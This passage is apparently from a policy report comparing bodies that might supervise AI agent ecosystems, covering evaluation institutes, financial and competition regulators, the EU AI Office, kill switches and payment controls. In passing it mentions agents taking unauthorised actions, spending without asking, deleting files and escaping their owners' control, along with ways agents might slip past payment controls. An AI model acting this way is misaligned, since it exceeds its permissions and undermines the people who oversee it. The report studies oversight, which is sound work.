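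Fund managers and some SEC officials said the OFR's 2013 report on asset management misunderstood the industry. The Trump administration cut the office's staff and budget in 2018. Republican senators tried to end its funding in 2025, but Senate rules blocked the proposal. The office has been slow to use its powers. Runs on short-term loans secured by bonds caused much of the damage in the 2008 financial crisis, but the OFR did not adopt a rule to collect daily data on the least visible part of that market until 2024.

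### Which lessons apply to AI agents

The FDA had epidemiologists long before Vioxx but gave them little money and no power to act, so having separate staff was not enough. The agency improved without needing a separate institution. One Act gave it new powers and more money and ordered it to build Sentinel, so it is hard to say which change mattered most. The OFR shows the risk of setting up an institution only to study a system. It had good researchers and the legal power to obtain data, but it depended on other bodies to act and on politicians who could cut its budget.

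An AI institute that took on surveillance could repeat the FDA's old imbalance. Its evaluators would have the prestige and the urgent deadlines, since developers want results before release, while a few economists would do work that could always be postponed. The Institute of Medicine's remedy, a surveillance specialist on every review team with a formal say, would be easy to copy. But the institutes can't keep a model off the market, as the FDA can a drug.

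Drugs are also easier to compare than AI agents. Some drugs interact inside a patient's body, but they do not adapt to compete with each other. Epidemiologists can therefore use people on an older drug as a fair comparison after adjusting for age and illness. Pricing agents respond to rivals, so shops without them may not be a fair comparison. The crash of 2010 is a closer parallel because the harm came from programs reacting to one another.

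Sentinel's design is attractive for supervising agents because firms could keep their own logs and return only totals. It works for drugs because the same insurer usually pays for a patient's prescription and her later hospital stay. In the washing machine sale, however, three different firms would record the search, the price change and the payment. Adding their totals together would not show that one agent's search had raised the price it then paid. A supervisor would need records linked from firm to firm, as in the audit trail, to see that.

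Financial regulators also started with advantages that an agent supervisor would lack. Brokers had to register and already kept records of their orders, and the SEC could punish those that did not report. Even so, the audit trail took a decade. A shop that rents a model to answer customers or set prices usually has no licence that a regulator could revoke and no standard reporting form to fill in. Rules for the most powerful AI mostly apply to its makers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared three sets of rules that use the computing power spent on training as a threshold, and found that none attached a duty to the later use of the model. Before a supervisor could ask deployers for records in a common format, someone would have to require deployers to identify themselves.

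## Which institution would be best placed to supervise agent ecosystems?

No public body has both the expertise and the legal powers to supervise AI agents across the economy. Evaluation institutes understand how models fail but cannot demand records from deployers. Financial authorities can demand records, but mostly from the firms they regulate. For now, it is probably most practical for institutes to advise regulators that already have legal powers, although some deployers would still have no effective supervisor.

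### Six tests

Each candidate has to answer six questions:

- Skills: do its staff understand both AI models and the markets in which agents work?
- Data: can it legally require deployers to hand over records?
- Power to act: can it order a firm to change or stop an agent, and punish a refusal?
- Coverage: does its remit include every sector that uses agents?
- Independence: can it criticise a developer without losing something it needs from that developer?
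- Speed: could it start soon, and respond quickly when something goes wrong?

An institution can hire or borrow people whose skills it lacks, but usually only a legislature can give it new legal powers, so data and power to act deserve more weight than skills. The importance of speed depends on the harm. A fault that charges customers twice can spread in minutes, but pricing agents may keep grocery prices high for years, which gives a slower institution time to find out.

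### An evaluation institute with a wider remit

The best argument for an institute such as AISI is that its staff may already know the model that has gone wrong. Suppose several payment companies' fraud checks start rejecting honest customers on the same morning. If the cause is a model update, AISI could run the old and new versions on the same tasks, find out what changed and call someone it knows at the developer. AISI also works across industries, and the monitor of agent tools it built with the Bank of England was a small step toward supervision.

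AISI has no legal powers, so Parliament would have to pass a law before AISI could demand a shop's logs. That law could damage AISI's existing work, because developers would have a reason to share less voluntarily with a body that could fine them. METR's inquiry at OpenAI provides a little evidence for this worry. METR had no power to punish anyone, but its wish to stay welcome at other companies still affected some of its drafting.

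The objection would be much weaker if testing were compulsory. Drug companies send their trial results to the FDA even though it can penalise them, because they cannot sell a new drug otherwise. While testing stays voluntary, AISI could separate its testers from its supervisors and promise developers that the supervisors would never see what the testers learned, but the supervisors would then lose the testers' knowledge, which is the main reason to choose an institute.

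AISI has also had trouble itself with the conduct it would be supervising. A deployer facing a penalty for its agents' unauthorised actions would surely cite the July incident in AISI's own tests.

### Financial authorities

The Bank of England supervises banks and insurers. It also oversees the stability of the financial system as a whole, which is called macroprudential supervision. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets. Both can require regulated firms to answer questions and can fine them.

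Macroprudential supervision is the closest existing job to supervising an agent ecosystem, because its staff already ask whether firms that each look safe could fail together. In April 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee how the Bank was applying macroprudential supervision to AI (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden, 2026). The MPs had accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden replied that financial firms did not yet appear to use agents in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow rapidly. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

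The Bank is also working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to simulate markets in which AI agents trade. The researchers want to know which features of an agent's design lead to herding, in which many traders buy or sell together and exaggerate a price movement. They could then test remedies, such as building public goals into the agents' instructions or stopping trading across a whole market. The Bank already has experience of exercises in which human firms react to each other's decisions over several rounds.

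An evaluation institute could build the same simulation, but the Bank can also compare it with the real market. If simulated agents all sold within a minute of bad news, the Bank's staff could ask trading firms how their systems respond and look at what happened on the last day of bad market news. There may be little to compare at present, since Breeden (2026) said in a June speech, *Agents of change*, that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

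Payments may give financial authorities an even better view. None of the six deployers in the invented ecosystem is a financial firm, so no financial regulator could order the grocer to change its agent. But all 1,000 agents pay through Penny or Florin, and the FCA could ask those two companies for records covering every purchase. The records would show a wave of double charges within hours. They wouldn't show the prices customers saw before paying, or which model each deployer used.

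The Bank and the FCA collect regular data on AI much less often. They survey financial firms about it every two years, and the fourth survey was due in 2026. With a gap that long, they could miss most of a change as fast as the growth in payment tools that AISI's study found.

The Treasury can also designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system, and regulators can then supervise the services it provides to financial firms. The rules date from November 2024, but the Treasury had not designated any company by April 2026. The Treasury Committee wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Designation would help most where many firms depend on the same supplier, since regulators could question an AI company directly about the banks that rely on it.

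Breeden's tone changed between April and June. Her April letter defended the Bank's policy of applying the same rules whatever technology a firm uses, while keeping it under review. In June she said in a speech that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human could not realistically approve every action an agent takes. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech, which introduced no new rules, as a potential shift after years of insistence that existing frameworks were enough. Breeden also said that the Treasury planned to consult on how payment regulation should adapt to agents, and that the main questions would include how customers authorise an agent and who pays when it makes a mistake.

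The power to stop agents could itself cause harm. The Bank and the FCA run an Artificial Intelligence Consortium with members from banks, technology companies and universities. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members warned in February 2026 that a kill switch might also block payments across the financial system. In the invented ecosystem, if a regulator shut off Alder, the 700 agents that rent it would stop. If Penny could not approve payments without its Alder-based fraud check, another 200 agents would stop, leaving only the travel agent's 100 at work.

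The main objection to a financial authority is that its remit covers only finance. It could see that a shopper paid £395, but it has no duty to check whether she should have paid £380. Such overcharging could cost customers millions without threatening any bank. Agents that screen job applicants or book hospital appointments may involve no payment at all.

### The EU AI Office and national authorities

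The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law on AI, and it divides enforcement between EU and national authorities. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, supervise most of the systems built on those models. The Act doesn't mention agents separately. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of systems and models cover them, but describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

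The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that postponed the high-risk rules, also changed how supervision is divided between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for systems that a developer, or another company in the same group, builds on the developer's own general-purpose model. It is also responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems regardless of who builds them, including those for critical infrastructure, courts and regulated products, and certain systems provided by financial institutions.

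| Company and product | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A developer's general-purpose model | AI Office |
| An agent the developer builds on its own model | AI Office, with exceptions |
| A separate firm that uses the developer's agent | National authority |
| An agent that a firm builds on a rented model | National authority |
| An agent built into a very large online platform | AI Office |
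| A search service or other tool that agents use | Usually none |

The last row comes from *Regulating AI Agents*, which points out that the companies behind agents' tools often count as neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act relies mainly on contracts to make them cooperate.

Suppose a recruitment firm in Spain shortlists candidates with an agent built by the developer of its underlying model, and many candidates apply through a Polish start-up's agent, built on a rented model. Together the two agents filter out most applicants over 50. The AI Office would be responsible for the developer's agent and both models, while national authorities would be responsible for the recruitment firm and the start-up. Each authority might find that the part it examined met the rules. *Regulating AI Agents* calls this a many-hands problem, in which no participant has a complete view of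 the risk, and suggests that the AI Office or another central body pool the information authorities already collect.

The AI Office's legal powers are strong where they apply. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models and require changes. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the agents it supervises, it can also enter business premises, copy records and order a company to keep its data, which would help investigators after an incident. A company that refuses can face a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover, or €5 million a day for a company with annual sales of €36.5 billion.

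*Regulating AI Agents* objects that the Act relies largely on what companies report before release, when nobody yet knows how an agent will behave in use. The 2026 amendments allow the AI Office to watch the agents it supervises while they are in use, because it can now order access to them after release and use its powers before it opens a formal investigation. But the information it receives without asking still comes mostly from before release, and its new powers don't cover deployers outside the developer's own group.

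Other limits would matter to an ecosystem supervisor:

- The AI Office may use the information it collects under its new powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. On a plain reading, it could not use a pricing agent's records to build a case under competition law.
- Companies must report a serious incident once they establish a causal link to their AI, which is difficult when two firms' agents cause the harm together.
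- Agents that deal with people must now disclose that they are AI. This rule would probably not require a shopping agent to identify itself to a retailer's pricing agent.
- If a national authority suspects a breach by a company that the AI Office supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

The amendments also promise the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget process. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the office had 125 staff in late 2025, including some economists, and that the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 200 people working on the Act. The office's senior technical staff earn $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at AISI. The Commission has invited bids from outside contractors to evaluate the safety and security of agents. Their work may supply some of the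 missing skills, but it would not improve the office's ability to study how agents affect one another.

### Competition, consumer and cybersecurity agencies

Shops, travel agencies and software companies mostly have no regulator of their own, but competition and consumer law applies to them all. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a whole market without accusing anyone of breaking the law, require firms to provide information, and order changes if it finds competition is working badly. These powers are well suited to supervising pricing agents, because such agents can keep prices high without making the kind of agreement that cartel law forbids. The US Federal Trade Commission can likewise order companies to answer detailed questions about their business without suspecting them of an offence.

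Germany's competition authority already collects the kind of data that an ecosystem supervisor would need. Since 2013 petrol stations have had to report price changes to it almost immediately, and Assad and colleagues used those reports to study the stations' pricing software. The reports showed every price but not which stations had bought the software, so the researchers had to infer this from sudden changes in how stations set prices. A supervisor could avoid this problem by also asking each shop which agent sets its prices.

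Extending this from one product to all of retail would be expensive, because petrol comes in a few standard grades, while a supermarket sells tens of thousands of products and may offer them at different prices to different customers. A competition authority would probably have to choose a few markets. Its market investigations also often take more than a year. It has no reason to look at agents that misuse data or delete files unless they harm consumers or competition.

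Cybersecurity agencies are another candidate. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre deals with attacks as they happen, in any industry, and its staff know how to reconstruct a break-in from the logs of several organisations. It would be an obvious agency to call first if a swarm of agents attacked a company. But it advises firms rather than regulating them, and because it belongs to an intelligence agency, shops might be reluctant to send it their customers' records. Its analysts also look for intruders, and the logs of pricing agents that raise prices together may show no sign of an attack.

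### A new body

A legislature could create a new body specifically to supervise agent ecosystems. The law could cover every sector, require large deployers to register and report in a common format, and fund the body through fees, so that it would not depend on developers' goodwill or another agency's priorities. Its staff could include economists and network scientists from the start.

Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, proposes tools that such a body might use. Denton works in payments operations at the Bank of England but wrote in a personal capacity on the Bank's staff blog. The argument starts from the observation that agents need money to do much in the world, whether to hire people, rent computers or buy advertising. Most payments pass through a few networks that can already identify, measure and block them, as they do to enforce sanctions and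 money-laundering rules. Governments could adapt those controls for agents in several steps:

1. Require anyone who gives an agent a payment account to register the account.
2. Limit how much the agent can spend, or what it can buy.
3. Flag unusual payments so that a person can check them.
4. Cut off the agent's access to payments in an emergency.

People's own accounts would be unaffected, and governments could relax the rules if agents proved safe. Registration would also show how many agents can pay for things, which nobody knows now.

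The spending limits would need careful design. If a million registered agents may each spend £500 a day, and a faulty update makes 1 per cent of them spend the maximum, they could lose £5 million in a day without any agent exceeding its limit. The supervisor could instead limit the combined spending of all agents that use the same model, but only if owners also registered the model and updated the entry whenever they switched.

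Denton accepts that agents could pay in cryptocurrency, but expects that most would still have to exchange it for ordinary money somewhere, and that a regulator could watch those exchanges. That seems reasonable while few shops and workers accept cryptocurrency directly. But AISI's tool study found a trend toward tools that transfer cryptocurrency, and if it continues, Denton's expectation will become less reasonable. People can get around the rules more easily by giving an agent their own card details. Denton mentions a journalist whose shopping agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking first. A card network might be unable to tell such a purchase from one the customer made.

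Payment controls also have little effect on agents that don't spend money. The retailer's pricing agent only changes a number on a website, so a supervisor with all of Denton's powers would neither flag nor stop the £395 sale. The proposal is strongest against agents that spend without permission or have escaped their owners' control.

Supervising agent ecosystems does not require a new body. Denton suggests that a central bank might hold the emergency powers, consumer regulators might run the register and industry might set technical standards, and gives a new authority as the alternative. A new body could take even longer to become useful than the audit trail of American share trades did, and it would compete with the institutes for scarce staff.

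### A shared arrangement

Regulators with data and powers could instead call on an institute that understands models. Suppose payment companies report an unusual number of failed agents, most of them running on Alder. The FCA could ask AISI to test Alder's latest version. If AISI found that the model now repeats a payment request when a reply is slow, the FCA could tell the payment companies to reject duplicates that afternoon, and AISI could ask the developer to fix the model. The CMA could later check whether the affected shops had refunded their customers. None of this would require a new law, as long as the payment companies recorded which model each agent used.

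Parts of the arrangement already exist. Breeden told MPs in a letter that the Bank works with AISI on the risks that frontier agents pose to financial stability. She also mentioned the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which the CMA, the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator coordinate. In her June speech, she said central banks should draw on AI security institutes' model testing.

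The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar view among the Consortium's members. In June 2026, one group proposed that supervisors ask whether the wider system can observe, test and contain agents, as well as whether each firm can use them safely. The group distinguished outages, which everyone notices within minutes, from similar errors that build up slowly at many firms and might become visible only when someone compares the firms. Members thought regulators would have to provide that comparison, and some wanted more standardised reporting of AI incidents.

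These are members' opinions, not official policy, and the members include employees of Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, which sell AI services to banks. The sharing is also partial. Officials from the Treasury, Ofcom and the data protection regulator attended as observers in both February and June, but the attendance lists include nobody from AISI or the CMA.

The main difficulty is deployers that fall between the regulators' remits. A furniture shop's sales agent might concern the CMA if it misleads customers and the data protection regulator if it leaks their addresses, but neither is responsible for finding out how many shops use the same agent. Confidentiality rules would also slow the work, since British law limits how the FCA can share what firms tell it. And an adviser is easy to ignore, as the FDA's safety staff were before 2007.

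A written duty to respond would reduce that last problem. The EU's four-month rule could be a template if reversed, so that when an institute warned a regulator about a shared model, the regulator had to reply with its decision and reasons. If a fault were spreading through payments, the regulator would have to reply within hours. Someone would also have to be in charge when several regulators are involved. In Britain, the financial authorities could lead on incidents involving payments or trading, and the CMA on those in other consumer markets.

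### How the candidates compare

The table rates each candidate as it stood in 2026, before any change in the law. Several ratings for a new body depend on the law that would create it.

| Candidate | Skills | Data | Power to act | Coverage | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation institute | Partial | Poor | Poor | Good | Partial | Partial |
| Financial authority | Partial | Good, in finance | Good, in finance | Poor | Good | Partial |
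| EU AI Office and national authorities | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Poor |
| Competition or consumer agency | Partial | Partial | Good | Good | Good | Poor |
| Cybersecurity agency | Partial | Poor | Poor | Good | Partial | Good |
| New body | Poor at first | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Poor |
| Shared arrangement | Good | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

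The ratings for data, power and coverage have the best support, because they follow from laws and from what officials have said about their own powers. For example, the amended Act limits the AI Office's reach over deployers. The evidence on speed is weaker, consisting of legal deadlines, the Treasury's slowness to designate critical suppliers, and the years that American regulators took to build their systems. A government in a crisis might move faster.

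The skills ratings are based mostly on job advertisements and the kind of work each body does, while the independence ratings rest largely on argument. No evaluation institute has yet had the power to fine a developer, so nobody knows whether developers would stop cooperating with one that could. Financial authorities are rated well on independence because developers have little to withhold from them today, but this could change if the authorities came to depend on institutes, or on the developers themselves, for access to models.

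The shared arrangement is the only candidate without a poor rating, partly because the ratings assume its members would cooperate. If they didn't, its skills rating would drop to partial, because the people who understand the models wouldn't be working with the people who hold the records. Another advantage is that governments can try the arrangement on a single question, such as how many payment companies rely on the same model for fraud checks, before they pass any laws.

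The choice would change if the harm appeared in unexpected places. If most of it involved payments, financial authorities could do much of the supervision, with occasional help from an institute. If it involved high prices in ordinary shops, the CMA would be better placed to lead, and its slowness would matter less. If it appeared mainly in areas such as recruitment or housing, where no regulator routinely collects data on agents, the case for a new body would be much stronger.
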